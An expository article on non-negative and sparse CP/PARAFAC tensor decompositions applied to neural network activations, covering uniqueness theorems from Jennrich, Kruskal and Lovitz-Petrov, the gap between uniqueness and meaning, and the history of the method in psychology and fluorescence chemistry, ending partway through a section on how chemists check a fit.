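# Non-negative and sparse tensor decompositions of neural network activations: when the factors are unique and when they mean something

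## Activations as multi-way arrays

A canonical polyadic (CP) decomposition writes an array with three or more indices as a sum of simple product patterns. Psychologists began using it in 1970 under the names CANDECOMP and PARAFAC, and chemists adopted it in 1981. Its main attraction is that under known conditions only one such sum fits the data, whereas a two-way table usually has infinitely many that fit equally well. Chemists and imaging researchers often also require the patterns to be non-negative or mostly zeros, and they interpret the patterns as real substances or materials. Since about 2018, researchers have applied the same tools to the numbers inside trained neural networks, hoping to find the parts a network uses to build its answers.

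### From a network to an array

An artificial neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation for a given input to the network. Training adjusts the weights, and nobody decides in advance what a particular unit should respond to.

In many networks the fixed function is ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, x), which keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with zero. Activations after a ReLU are never negative and many are exactly zero, so non-negative and sparse methods seem to suit them. These methods suit current language models less well. The feed-forward layers of these models process each word position separately. According to *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026), these layers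 commonly use SiLU or GELU, smooth relatives of ReLU that dip slightly below zero, and then multiply the result by a second weighted sum, which can have either sign.

Recording each unit's activation on each input gives a matrix. Adding a third index makes it a tensor, an array with three or more indices, called modes. Fixing one of the three indices gives a matrix called a slice.

Software can decompose any three-way array, but the result makes sense only if each position along a mode means the same thing in every slice. *The structure is the message* (Tan and Meyer, 2024), an introduction for biologists, illustrates this rule with cell samples. "Sample" can be a mode if "Sample 1" from liver and "Sample 1" from skin come from the same patient, but not if they are just the first replicate from each tissue, because then they have nothing in common. Three common ways of arranging activations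 differ in how well they satisfy this rule.

In an array of unit by stimulus by time, from a network that processes its input step by step, unit 12 and stimulus 5 are the same in every slice, but time step 20 means the same thing only if all trials share a common clock. Recordings from living neurons have the same problem. *Single-Trial Representations of Decision-Related Variables by Decomposed Frontal Corticostriatal Ensemble Activity* aligned all trials to the moment of the animal's choice and computed firing in 200-millisecond windows that moved in 50-millisecond steps. An artificial network needs no such alignment if its trials have identical timing, but a network that reads sentences has no common clock, since the twentieth word of one sentence has no particular relation to the twentieth word of another.

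The second arrangement, image by position by channel, comes from convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters at every location of an image. The outputs of one filter across all locations form a channel, so channel 40 measures the same thing at every position and in every image. Position 12 is always the same place in the frame but not on the object, so it may hold a beak in one photograph and sky in the next. Treating position as a mode is therefore defensible for centred portraits but much less so for ordinary photographs.

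The input-by-unit-by-layer array is the weakest of the three, because unit 17 of layer 3 and unit 17 of layer 4 have only their number in common. The numbering is arbitrary, since swapping two units within a layer, together with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged. Treating the two as the same unit repeats the "Sample 1" mistake. The array works better for networks in which each layer adds its output to a running vector of fixed length. Coordinate 17 is then the same slot at every depth, though it need not carry the same content. PARAFAC2 is a variant of CP for arrays with one unaligned mode, and Tan and Meyer recommend it for ragged data that plain CP cannot handle.

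### The CP model

The building block is the rank-one component, an array in which every entry is a product of one number per mode:

x_ijk = a_i · b_j · c_k

Tan and Meyer use the example of four people's diets, with three nutrients and two meals. The person factor is (2, 1, 4, 3), the nutrient factor is (2, 1, 3) and the meal factor is (1, 2). Each entry in the array is the product of one number from each factor, so the third person's dinner contains 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 of the third nutrient. All four people eat the same mixture of nutrients in different amounts, and everyone's dinner is twice the size of their lunch. For activations, the three vectors would describe how much each unit contributes to a pattern, how strongly each stimulus evokes it, and how it changes over time.

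Real arrays need several such components. The CP model adds up R of them:

x_ijk ≈ Σ_r a_ir · b_jr · c_kr, with r running from 1 to R

The vectors in component r are its factors. The factors of one mode, placed side by side, form that mode's factor matrix, which is A for units, B for stimuli and C for times. A 7 × 6 × 5 array has 210 entries, while the factors of four components have only 4 × (7 + 6 + 5) = 72. The order of positions along a mode does not affect the fit. Swapping two time points only swaps the corresponding two entries in each time factor, so a smooth time course in a plain CP fit comes from the data.

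CP uses fewer numbers because it makes the strong assumption that, within a component, the pattern across units stays fixed and stimuli and times can only scale it up or down. A CP fit will still return factors when this assumption fails. Pellegrino, Stein and Cayco-Gajic (2024), in *Dimensionality reduction beyond neural subspaces with slice tensor component analysis*, argue that brain recordings also contain neural sequences and slowly changing patterns that a fixed pattern across neurons may miss, and they built a different decomposition for them.

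The rank of a tensor is the smallest R for which the sum is exact. A decomposition with R terms proves only that the rank is at most R, as the *Tensor Cookbook* (2026) points out, and finding the rank is computationally hard in general. Kolda and Bader's standard 2008 survey, *Tensor Decompositions and Applications*, mentions a 9 × 9 × 9 tensor whose rank was then known only to be between 18 and 23. The non-negative rank is the smallest number of components that gives an exact sum when all factors must be non-negative, and it may exceed the rank, as *Parallel Algorithms for Constrained Tensor Factorization* (2014) notes. With noisy data, analysts look for a good approximation, trying several values of R to find the point where further components stop improving the fit by much. The choice of R matters for interpretation because the components of a three-component fit may not reappear in a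 four-component fit.

The main alternative is the Tucker decomposition, which allows a different number of factors for each mode and uses a small core array of weights g to combine every factor with every factor from the other modes: x_ijk ≈ Σ_pqs g_pqs · a_ip · b_jq · c_ks. CP is the special case in which the core is zero except where p = q = s. If two drugs act on different organs with the same time course, Tucker can store that time factor once, whereas CP has to repeat it in two components. But Tucker is harder to interpret, because four organ factors, two drug factors and three time factors give 24 possible interactions to inspect. Its factors are also not unique. As Kolda and Bader show, one can multiply any factor matrix by an invertible matrix, apply the inverse to the core, and reproduce the same array. Tucker is good for compression, but without further constraints there is no reason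 to prefer one of these equivalent sets of factors over another.

### Fitting by alternating least squares

Finding all three factor matrices at once is a hard optimization problem. It becomes easy when two of them are known, because the model is then linear in the third. Alternating least squares, which Kolda and Bader call the "workhorse" algorithm for CP, starts from a guess and repeats three steps:

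1. Hold B and C fixed and solve for A. For each unit i, the recorded values over all pairs (j, k) are a weighted sum of R known patterns b_jr · c_kr, and ordinary linear regression gives the weights a_i1 to a_iR.
2. Hold A and C fixed and solve for B in the same way.
3. Hold A and B fixed and solve for C.

The loop stops when the error no longer falls appreciably. *Convergence of the alternating least squares algorithm for CP tensor decompositions* (2025) uses essentially the same loop, but rescales the columns of each factor matrix to a standard length after every update and keeps their original lengths as separate weights. No exact step can increase the squared error, but the procedure may still stop short of the best fit. The answer can also depend heavily on the starting guess, so analysts run the procedure from many starting points. If the factors change from run to run, Tan and Meyer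 take this to mean that R is too large or that the problem needs more constraints.

With the non-negativity constraint, step 1 finds the A with no negative entries that gives the smallest squared error for the current B and C. Steps 2 and 3 change in the same way. *Parallel Nonnegative CP Decomposition of Dense Tensors* (2018) states that each of these subproblems is still convex, so a solver cannot get stuck in a poor local solution within a step. The full sequence of steps can still end in one. The regression formula no longer applies, and every step needs its own iterative solver.

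*The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2014) gives a fast shortcut for matrices, which is to solve the ordinary regression and then set the negative weights to zero. This does not always produce the best non-negative answer. Suppose the known patterns are (1, 0) and (1, 1) and the data are (0, 1). Ordinary regression gives the weights −1 and 1, an exact fit. Setting the −1 to zero leaves (1, 1), with a squared error of 1. The best non-negative weights are 0 and 1/2, with a squared error of 1/2. The shortcut misses them because it does not adjust the second weight after setting the first to zero. The error can therefore rise between steps, so the shortcut suits the early, rough stage of a fit better than the end.

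### Why a matrix does not determine its factors

With only two modes, the same idea is a matrix factorization: X = AB, where the columns of A are factors over units and the rows of B are factors over stimuli. For any invertible matrix Q,

AB = (AQ)(Q⁻¹B)

The right-hand side has different factors but the same product. People usually call this the rotation ambiguity, although Q can be any invertible matrix.

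Suppose two units respond to two stimuli, with responses (2, 1) for the first unit and (1, 2) for the second. The first row of the table gives one factorization of these data, and two choices of Q turn it into the factorizations in the other rows. All three reproduce the data exactly.

| Q (by rows) | Factors over units | Factors over stimuli |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), (0, 1) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) |
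| (1, 1), (1, −1) | (1, 1) and (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) and (0.5, −0.5) |
| (2, 1), (1, 2) | (2, 1) and (1, 2) | (1, 0) and (0, 1) |

In the first row, each component belongs to one unit. In the second, one component is common to both units and the other contrasts them. In the third, each component belongs to one stimulus. A researcher could base a plausible account of the network on any of the three. Requiring the factors to be non-negative rules out only the second row, so non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) needs more than the sign constraint to give a single answer.

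If we record the same units and stimuli at a second time, when the first component of the first row has doubled in strength and the second has not changed, the new slice has the responses (4, 2) and (1, 2). CP requires both slices to share their unit and stimulus factors and to differ only in the weight of each component. The second row of the table cannot produce the new slice, because every reweighting of it gives equal numbers on the diagonal, and the new diagonal is 4 and 2. The third row cannot produce it either, because the first column would have to stay proportional to (2, 1), and it is now (4, 1). Only the first row can produce both slices. If both components had doubled, the second slice would have been a multiple of the first and would not have ruled out any row. The third mode helps when the components vary differently along it, and Kruskal's theorem turns this into a general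 condition.

### Identifiable and meaningful

Factors are identifiable, or unique, if the data determine them up to order and scale. The data cannot determine order or scale, because the components can be listed in any order, and doubling a unit factor while halving the matching stimulus factor leaves their product unchanged.

A factor is meaningful if a test other than the fit shows that it corresponds to something that exists or acts outside the fit. A unique factor may not be meaningful. For example, the singular value decomposition, the matrix method behind principal component analysis (PCA), removes the rotation ambiguity by requiring the factors to be orthogonal, which makes its answer unique as long as the singular values differ. For the two-unit example, it returns the second row of the table whether or not anything in the network corresponds to a sum and a difference. Martellone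 (2025), in *Using Canonical Polyadic Decomposition of Neural Tensors*, built a synthetic case with two overlapping groups of neurons and two stimuli. The first principal component was roughly the sum of the two groups' activity, with 84.9% of the variance, and the second was roughly the difference, with 15.1%. The orthogonality requirement made these components unique, but nothing required the neurons' activity to be orthogonal, and neither component matched a stimulus.

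A factor can also be true without being identifiable. The first row of the table may well describe how the two units work, but the single matrix gives no reason to prefer it to the alternatives. Identifiability would leave only one candidate, though that candidate may still be an artefact of the model's form or of the chosen R.

Writers on neural networks often infer that factors are interpretable because they are unique. Tarasov and colleagues list among the strengths of CP that it is "unique under mild condition, hence interpretable factors", and *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks* (2025) likewise draws a direct implication for interpretability from uniqueness. This inference also requires that the array arose as a sum of products of meaningful components. *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) comes closer to stating this premise when it describes the usual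 aim of tensor decomposition as the recovery of "ground-truth latent factors". A chemist who has mixed three known substances can compare each factor with a measurement of the pure substance. The components of a trained network aren't known in advance, so their interpretation has to be tested differently, for instance by suppressing one component inside the network and checking whether the output changes as its proposed meaning would lead us to expect.

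## Uniqueness from the product form alone, 1927 to 2023

Psychologists hoped that a unique set of factors would be the real one well before anyone had proved that factors could be unique. In *Uniqueness of Tensor Decompositions with Applications to Polynomial Identifiability*, Bhaskara, Charikar and Vijayaraghavan (2013) trace tensor decomposition to the mathematician Frank Hitchcock, who wrote tensors as sums of products in 1927, and the psychologist Raymond Cattell, who in 1944 was looking for a way to choose between rival accounts of the same test scores.

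### Axes that nobody can rotate

Factor analysis explains the scores of many people on many tests by a few hidden factors. It is a matrix factorization, so it has the rotation ambiguity. Harshman (1970), in *Foundations of the PARAFAC procedure*, gives the example of intelligence. The same table of correlations between tests could yield either a single general ability plus many specific skills, or a set of correlated abilities. Louis Thurstone, a founder of the method, thought that looking for the one right answer was "an illusory hunt for absolutes". Harshman considered the two accounts different hypotheses because they predict different losses after brain damage. He attributed the ambiguity to the model, which he thought was too weak to separate them.

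Most psychologists rotated their factors to "simple structure", in which each test depends on as few factors as possible. They defended this by pointing out that the same factors recurred across studies. Harshman replied that if the true structure is not simple, rotating it towards simplicity distorts it, and the same rule applied to similar data will produce the same distortion each time. Replication therefore cannot show that the rule for choosing the axes was right. The same caution applies to factors that recur when somebody retrains a network and repeats the analysis.

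Cattell wanted to get the missing information from a second study in which the same factors operate at different strengths. He reasoned that if a real influence such as hunger matters twice as much in the second study, its effect on every measurement doubles, whereas the effects of a mathematical artefact need not change in proportion. The analyst therefore looks for axes along which each factor's loadings (the weights of the tests on that factor) in one study are a constant multiple of its loadings in the other. Cattell called this principle "parallel proportional profiles", but he could apply it only to uncorrelated factors. In a trial on rats, the experimenter varied food deprivation more in one group and water deprivation more in another. Cattell doubted that his method had given a meaningful solution, while simple structure gave recognizable drives.

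Harshman built the proportionality into the model instead of applying it in the rotation step. For each factor, he multiplied the person's score, the test's loading and the factor's strength on that occasion, then added these products across factors. This is the CP model with people, tests and occasions as its modes, and it allows correlated factors. It applies to what he called system variation, where an occasion raises or lowers a factor for everyone in the same proportion. It does not fit a case where hunger rises in some rats and falls in others, because each factor has only one strength per occasion.

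J. Douglas Carroll and Jih-Jie Chang arrived at the same model in the same year from judgments of similarity, as Willem Heiser recounts in a 2016 retrospective for the Psychometric Society. Psychologists place stimuli in a space so that similar ones lie close together. Rotating the axes of that space leaves all distances unchanged, so the axes mean nothing by themselves. Carroll and Chang let each person stretch or shrink a common set of axes. For person i, the squared distance between stimuli j and k is then

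d²_ijk = Σ_t w_it (x_jt − x_kt)²

where x_jt is the position of stimulus j on axis t and w_it is the importance of that axis to person i. Suppose one person attends mostly to colour and another mostly to shape. Stretching the space along the colour and shape axes reproduces both sets of judgments, and stretching it along mixtures of the two does not. A standard transformation turns the distances into Σ_t w_it · x_jt · x_kt, which is a CP model with the stimuli in two of its modes. Carroll and Chang then treated the two appearances of x as separate unknowns. That made the model linear in each set of unknowns and led them to alternating least squares.

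Harshman tried his version on speech, using an array of the pitch and first three resonances of the voice for 11 people speaking eight vowels. Three factors fitted the array with an error of perhaps 5%. Across the vowels, they resembled three dimensions that phoneticians had worked out from listening and tongue position: open or closed, rounded or spread, and front or back. This is evidence that the factors mean something, because the phoneticians had worked out their dimensions without using the fit. The evidence was incomplete because rounding and backness vary symmetrically over these eight vowels, so Harshman could not tell which factor matched rounding and which matched backness.

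### Jennrich's argument

In tests, Harshman's procedure recovered the factors he had used to generate synthetic data. Robert Jennrich, a colleague at the University of California, Los Angeles, proved that it must do so under certain conditions. The modern form of the argument uses eigenvectors, the vectors that a matrix only rescales.

Take an array with two slices, X₁ and X₂, each with R rows and R columns. The slices share the factor matrices A and B and differ only in the strength of each component. If the diagonal matrices D₁ and D₂ hold those strengths, then

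X₁ = A D₁ Bᵀ and X₂ = A D₂ Bᵀ

If A, B and D₁ are invertible, multiplying the second slice by the inverse of the first removes B:

X₂X₁⁻¹ = A D₂ Bᵀ (Bᵀ)⁻¹ D₁⁻¹ A⁻¹ = A (D₂D₁⁻¹) A⁻¹

The right-hand side is an eigendecomposition. The columns of A are the eigenvectors of X₂X₁⁻¹, and each eigenvalue is the ratio of a component's strength in the second slice to its strength in the first. When these ratios all differ, the two slices determine A up to the order and scale of its columns.

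For example, let X₁ have the rows (1, 2) and (0, 1), and let X₂ have the rows (2, 3) and (0, 1).

1. The inverse of X₁ has the rows (1, −2) and (0, 1), so X₂X₁⁻¹ has the rows (2, −1) and (0, 1).
2. This matrix has the eigenvalues 2 and 1. The eigenvector for 2 is (1, 0), and the eigenvector for 1 is (1, 1). These are the two factors of the first mode.
3. Multiplying X₁ on the left by the inverse of A gives the rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), which are the factors of the second mode.
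4. The same multiplication on X₂ gives (2, 2) and (0, 1). The first component has doubled and the second has stayed the same, so the factors of the third mode are (1, 2) and (1, 1).

Each slice alone has infinitely many factorizations, and the pair has one.

*Polynomial-time Tensor Decomposition under the Kruskal Condition and the Lovitz-Petrov Generalization* (Sivan, 2026) describes how to prepare larger arrays for the method by compressing each of the first two modes to R dimensions and replacing the slices with two random weighted sums of them. The method then works whenever A and B each have linearly independent columns and no two columns of C are parallel.

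Jennrich's original proof, which Harshman printed, used no eigenvectors but made a stronger assumption, that all three factor matrices have independent columns. Jennrich wrote the factors of a rival decomposition as combinations of the original ones and showed that the two sums can be equal only if each combination contains just one original factor. Harshman noticed that his synthetic tests succeeded under weaker conditions than the theorem required.

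The eigenvector argument also shows that some arrays have no such decomposition. Let X₁ be the identity matrix and let X₂ have the rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). X₂ rotates every vector by 90 degrees, so it has no real eigenvectors, and no sum of two real components can produce these slices. The array has rank 3. Rank 2 and rank 3 both occur with positive probability in random 2 × 2 × 2 arrays.

### Kruskal's condition

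Jennrich's argument requires at least R units and at least R stimuli. In 1977 Joseph Kruskal removed this restriction with a finer measure of linear independence. The Kruskal rank of a matrix is the largest k for which every set of k columns is linearly independent, whereas ordinary rank requires only one independent set of that size. The columns (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 3 but Kruskal rank 2, because the last is the sum of the first two.

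Let k_A, k_B and k_C be the Kruskal ranks of the three factor matrices. Kruskal proved that a decomposition into R components is unique if

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2R + 2

In the worked example every Kruskal rank is 2, so the sum is 6, exactly what two components require. Any decomposition that meets the conditions for the eigenvector method also satisfies Kruskal's inequality, because its Kruskal ranks sum to at least R + R + 2. Kruskal's condition also covers some arrays that are too small for that method. In a 4 × 4 × 4 array, five components can have Kruskal rank 4 in every mode, which gives a sum of 12, the minimum for five components. The eigenvector method does not apply there because a factor matrix with four rows cannot have five independent columns.

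Nicholas Sidiropoulos and Rasmus Bro later extended the theorem to m modes, where the Kruskal ranks must add up to at least 2R + m − 1. Each extra mode adds its own Kruskal rank to the sum but raises the required total by only 1. With m = 2, the condition becomes k_A + k_B ≥ 2R + 1, which is impossible because neither rank can exceed R. The condition therefore never guarantees that a matrix factorization is unique, as expected from the rotation ambiguity.

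Parallel factors in a single mode are enough to break the condition. Suppose the second component of the worked example had doubled as well. Both factors of the third mode would be (1, 2), k_C would fall to 1, and the sum would be 5. X₂X₁⁻¹ would be twice the identity matrix and every vector would be an eigenvector, so any factorization of the first slice would also fit the second once doubled.

For any R, two parallel factors in one mode likewise leave a sum of at most 2R + 1. The two components then form a single matrix, a₁b₁ᵀ + a₂b₂ᵀ, repeated at different strengths along the third mode, and that matrix has a rotation ambiguity. So if two groups of units in a network respond to different stimuli with the same time course, a CP fit cannot separate them, however many units and stimuli the array contains. The remedy is to change the experiment so that their time courses differ.

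### What holds for almost every tensor

Parallel factors seem rare, and many uniqueness results treat them as exceptions. A tensor format is generically identifiable at R components if almost every tensor built from R components in that format has only one decomposition. "Almost every" means that all the exceptions satisfy some polynomial equation that most tensors do not. For example, two factors (p, q) and (s, t) are parallel only if pt − qs = 0, and four numbers drawn at random from continuous distributions satisfy this equation with probability zero.

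If the factors of a 7 × 6 × 5 array are random, their Kruskal ranks are as large as the array allows. With eight components the ranks are 7, 6 and 5, which add up to the 18 that Kruskal's theorem requires. The theorem therefore guarantees uniqueness for almost every sum of eight components, but it cannot cover nine. Uniqueness usually extends to more components than the theorem covers. After removing the arbitrary scales, each component has 7 + 6 + 5 − 2 = 16 free numbers, so 14 components would have 224, more than the array's 210 entries. A computer-assisted proof shows that, for a large range of array sizes, almost every tensor with fewer components than the limit set by this count has only one decomposition, apart from a short list of exceptional formats. Mathematicians conjecture the same for all sizes.

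These results also explain why a good fit with few components is informative. Eight components in this array have 128 free numbers, so they can reproduce only a small subset of the possible arrays. If a recorded array is in that subset, the product form describes a real regularity in the data, whatever its cause.

A result that holds for almost every tensor may still fail for a particular one. Neither a trained network nor an experiment is a random draw. For example, if the experimenter always shows two features for the same length of time, their time factors may be parallel by design. Sparsity is a more general problem. Requiring a factor entry to be zero imposes a polynomial equation, so tensors with a given pattern of zeros have probability zero among all tensors of the same format and R. A theorem about almost every tensor could therefore be false for all of them. Establishing uniqueness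 for sparse activations requires either a generic result proved within the sparse family or a condition checked on the actual factors.

### Checking every subset of components

Kruskal's condition is something one can check on actual factors, but it is crude. Harm Derksen showed that nobody can lower its threshold, because some decompositions miss it by one and are not unique. Lovitz and Petrov (2021), in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition*, published in its journal form in 2023, improved on it by dropping Kruskal ranks altogether. For a subset S of the components, let d_j(S) be the dimension of the space that their factors span in mode j. The decomposition is unique if every subset of two or more components satisfies

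Σ_j (d_j(S) − 1) ≥ 2|S| − 1

where |S| is the number of components in the subset. Wang and Yuan (2026), in *Identifiability of Nonnegative Tensor Decompositions via Positive Scattering*, call the left-hand side a dimension budget. With three modes, a pair of components needs a budget of 3, so its factors must differ in direction in every mode. A set of three needs 5 out of a possible 6, so its factors may be dependent in one mode, but only if they are independent in the other two.

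Lovitz and Petrov give an example with five components in a 4 × 4 × 4 array. The first four are eᵢ ⊗ eᵢ ⊗ eᵢ for i = 1 to 4, and the fifth is (e₂ + e₃) ⊗ (e₂ + e₄) ⊗ (e₁ + e₄). In each mode, three of the five vectors are linearly dependent, so every Kruskal rank is 2. Kruskal's theorem requires the three ranks to sum to at least 12, but they sum to 6.

Yet the dependent set differs between modes: components 2, 3 and 5 in the first, 2, 4 and 5 in the second, and 1, 4 and 5 in the third. Components 2, 3 and 5 span two dimensions in the first mode and three in each of the others, which gives a budget of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, the minimum for three components. All five components span four dimensions in each mode, which gives a budget of 9, the minimum for five. The remaining subsets also meet the condition, so the decomposition is unique. A Kruskal rank depends only on the smallest dependent set of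 columns in its mode and ignores whether those components are independent in the other modes. This matters for activations, where one component's pattern across units may well be the sum of two others' while its stimuli and timing differ from theirs.

The proof compares two decompositions of the same tensor:

1. Suppose x₁ + … + x_R = y₁ + … + y_R, where every term is a rank-one component. Moving everything to one side gives 2R components that add up to zero.
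2. Lovitz and Petrov prove that a collection of n components splits if n is at most Σ_j (d_j − 1) + 1. "Splits" means that it falls into two groups whose spans have only zero in common. The condition on the full set of x's ensures that the 2R components do so.
3. The two groups add up to zero in total, and neither can cancel anything in the other, so each must add up to zero separately.
4. The subset conditions split the groups again. No group can shrink to a single component, because a single component is not zero. Counting the x's and y's then shows that every group ends as a pair with one of each, so every x equals some y.

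Checking the Lovitz-Petrov condition subset by subset is slow, since 20 components have more than a million subsets. In a preprint, Sivan shows that an algorithm can verify it in polynomial time, whereas verifying Kruskal's condition is NP-hard. Sivan also claims the first polynomial-time algorithm for finding the factors under either condition, which would answer a question that carried a $100 prize in 2014. The central step of this factor-finding algorithm is again an eigendecomposition. It assumes exact arithmetic and an exact sum, so it is not yet a method for recorded data.

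### Exact sums, known rank and noise

All of these theorems assume that an array equals a sum of R components, and they establish uniqueness only among sums of R or fewer. An analyst who uses more than R components loses the guarantee. Any component a ⊗ b ⊗ c (the product of those three factors) equals a′ ⊗ b ⊗ c plus (a − a′) ⊗ b ⊗ c for every choice of a′, so an exact sum of R components can also be written as an exact sum of R + 1 in infinitely many ways. Lovitz and Petrov found stronger conditions under which some of the original components must reappear even in a longer sum.

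Too few components cause a different problem. For matrices, the best approximation with one component is always part of a best approximation with two. For tensors it may not be, as Bhaskara and colleagues note, and sometimes no best approximation exists. One can still check Kruskal's condition or the Lovitz-Petrov condition on the factors of an imperfect fit. If either holds, the fitted sum has only one decomposition, but a different sum could still fit the recorded array nearly as well.

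Even an exact and unique sum may contain a component that is not a separate influence. Harshman generated a 3 × 3 × 3 array from two interacting factors, so that each value contained the contribution of each factor plus a term proportional to the product of the two. The ordinary linear model needed three components to fit the array, and all three were unique. Two were the original factors, and the loadings of the third were proportional to the products of the loadings of the other two. Harshman noticed this relation in the tables of loadings and took it as the sign of an interaction. He recommended plotting the loadings of any linear fit against one another to detect such relations. Interactions of this kind may also occur in networks, since the gated layers of language models multiply one signal by another.

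Noise changes the factors more when the components grow by similar amounts between the slices. In the worked example, changing the 3 in X₂ to 3.02 moves the second eigenvector only slightly, from (1, 1) to (0.98, 1). If the second component had instead grown by a factor of 1.98, nearly as much as the first, X₂ would have the rows (2, 3.98) and (0, 1.98), and the exact method would still return (1, 0) and (1, 1). But changing the 3.98 to 4, an error of half a percent, would move the second eigenvector to (0, 1). Kruskal's condition holds both before and after this change.

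Bhaskara and colleagues proved a version of Kruskal's theorem for decompositions that reproduce the array only approximately. They replaced the Kruskal rank with a robust rank, the largest k for which every set of k columns has a smallest singular value of at least 1/τ. This singular value measures how far the columns are from being linearly dependent, so a larger τ allows columns that are closer to dependence. Suppose a decomposition has R components, its factors have bounded length, and their robust ranks add up to at least 2R + 2. Then every other bounded decomposition with R components that reproduces the array to within ε has factors within ε′ of the original ones, provided that ε is smaller than ε′ divided by a polynomial in R, τ and the size of the array.

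The proofs for exact sums do not give this result because they match the components of the two decompositions in a chain of inductive steps. With approximate equality, the error grows at each step, so the initial error would have to be exponentially small. Bhaskara and colleagues kept Kruskal's outline but reworked its main lemma to avoid losing accuracy at every step. They also had to show first that the factors of any nearby bounded decomposition are far from linearly dependent. The bound on length matters because two huge components of opposite sign can nearly cancel and leave a small remainder that fits the data.

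Harshman's vowel data show that real data can come close to losing uniqueness. The loadings of the 11 speakers on the second and third factors had a correlation of 0.90. After scaling, they all lay between 0.93 and 1.08, so the two loading vectors were only about one degree apart. With both vectors scaled to length 1, the matrix they form has a smallest singular value of about 0.014, compared with 1 for perpendicular vectors, so τ is about 70. The differences between speakers that separate these two factors are about 2%, while the model's error is about 5%. But errors partly cancel over 352 measurements, and the vowel loadings were fairly stable when Harshman repeated the analysis. The speaker and resonance loadings were less stable, and he advised caution in interpreting them.

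Bhaskara and colleagues had in mind statistical models in which the array is an average over samples and the error shrinks as the sample grows. But a computer can record activations almost perfectly, so most of the gap between the array and a CP fit arises because the network doesn't follow the product form, and more recordings of the same kind will not close it. In fluorescence measurements on dilute mixtures, a physical law keeps this gap small. For a trained network, researchers need to measure the gap and compare it with how nearly parallel the fitted factors are.

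## Why the factors were real in chemistry and imaging, 1981 to 2016

A fluorescent substance absorbs light and emits light of a longer wavelength. A fluorometer illuminates a sample at one excitation wavelength at a time and measures the brightness at every emission wavelength. This gives one table per sample, called an excitation-emission matrix, and stacking the tables gives an array indexed by sample, emission wavelength and excitation wavelength. If the samples are dilute, the physics of fluorescence gives this array the form of a CP model.

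### The fluorescence law

For a single substance, the law follows from what happens to the light:

1. The sample absorbs part of the excitation light. By Beer's law, the absorbed fraction is 1 − 10^(−A), where the absorbance A is the concentration times the path length times the strength with which the substance absorbs that wavelength. When A is small, the fraction is close to 2.3A, so doubling the concentration doubles the absorbed light.
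2. The substance gives off a fixed share of the absorbed energy as light. It spreads this light over the emission wavelengths in the same proportions whichever wavelength excited it, because the molecule first relaxes to the same state.

The signal is therefore a product of three numbers: one for the concentration, one for the excitation wavelength and one for the emission wavelength. The light from different substances adds up, so R substances give

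x_ijk = Σ_r a_ir · b_jr · c_kr

Here a_ir is proportional to the concentration of substance r in sample i, b_r is the substance's emission spectrum, and c_r is its excitation spectrum.

Murphy, Stedmon and colleagues (2013), in *Fluorescence spectroscopy and multi-way techniques. PARAFAC*, list three assumptions behind this reading. The total signal must be the sum of the signals from a fixed number of substances. Each substance must have the same spectra in all samples and at all wavelengths, with brightness proportional to concentration. No two substances may have identical spectra or concentrations that rise and fall in perfect proportion. The last assumption corresponds to the rule against parallel factors that follows from Kruskal's theorem. The first two make up Beer's law. If the data depart from it significantly, Murphy and colleagues regard the components as neither physically nor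 chemically meaningful, even if the model fits well.

### From chromatography to three amino acids

Chemists first used the model on mixtures that they had partly separated. A liquid chromatograph pushes a mixture through a column, and different substances leave the column at different times. A video fluorometer at the outlet records an excitation-emission matrix at each moment, so a single run gives an array of time by excitation by emission. Appellof and Davidson (1981), in *Strategies for Analyzing Data from Video Fluorometric Monitoring of Liquid Chromatographic Effluents*, developed a method for identifying the substances in such a mixture. According to *History Multiway Chemistry* (2020), a set of slides from the software company Eigenvector, they cited Carroll and Chang and reinvented Harshman's PARAFAC.

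Other chemists reached the eigenvector argument through a laboratory procedure called rank annihilation. The analyst subtracts increasing amounts of a pure standard's table from the mixture's table until the rank of the remainder drops by one. The amount subtracted then gives the standard's concentration in the mixture. Appellof and Davidson (1983), in *Three-Dimensional Rank Annihilation for Multi-Component Determinations*, extended the procedure to three-way arrays and found that even partial separation in the column made it more sensitive. Avi Lorber then showed that finding the right amount is a generalized eigenvector problem, which a computer can solve in one step. Sanchez and Kowalski generalized the method in 1986, but according to Eigenvector, it sometimes returned complex numbers. A complex spectrum has no physical meaning, so a chemist who gets one knows the calculation has gone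 wrong.

The best-known test case is a set of five samples mixed in a laboratory from the amino acids tyrosine, tryptophan and phenylalanine. Each sample's fluorescence was measured at 201 emission wavelengths from 250 to 450 nanometres and 61 excitation wavelengths from 240 to 300 nanometres (R Documentation, *Amino acids fluorescence data*). *PARAFAC* (Bro, 1997), the tutorial that introduced many chemists to the method, uses these data as an example. A three-component model uses 3 × (5 + 201 + 61) = 801 numbers to reproduce 61,305 measurements. When fitted, it gives one component per amino acid, and its factors follow the emission and excitation spectra of the pure substances.

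None of the five tables could have determined the spectra alone, because a single table is a matrix and has the rotation ambiguity. The different proportions of the three substances across samples remove that ambiguity. The number of components was also known, because the experimenters had put exactly three fluorescent substances into the water. Eigenvector's *parafac*, a software manual, describes a larger example with 27 samples of hydroquinone, tryptophan, phenylalanine and dopa. A four-component model gives one component for each substance.

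The factors can also predict something that the fit did not use. *Anden ordens kalibrering i praksis* (2013), an article on the Danish chemistry site Kemifokus, fits a sample of pure tryptophan at a known concentration of 2.67 micromolar together with three other samples. The component that accounts for the pure sample must be tryptophan, and its strength there can be used to convert its strength in the other samples to concentrations. If it is 60% as strong in a mixture, the mixture contains about 1.6 micromolar tryptophan. The other substances need no standards, because the model gives each its own component. *Simultaneous determination of aromatic amino acids in different systems using three-way calibration* (2014) reports measuring the same three amino acids this way in cell culture and human plasma, despite three unknown fluorescent substances in the samples.

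### How chemists check a fit

In most applications nobody knows the number of substances beforehand. If the model has too few components, one may blend several substances, and if it has too many, two may share one substance and some of the noise. Hindmarch and colleagues (1997) simulated chromatograms of a chemical reaction and concluded that the choice of the number of components, R, was crucial to the result. They advised starting with too few components and adding more until each one's time course had a single peak, as the time course of a pure substance should.

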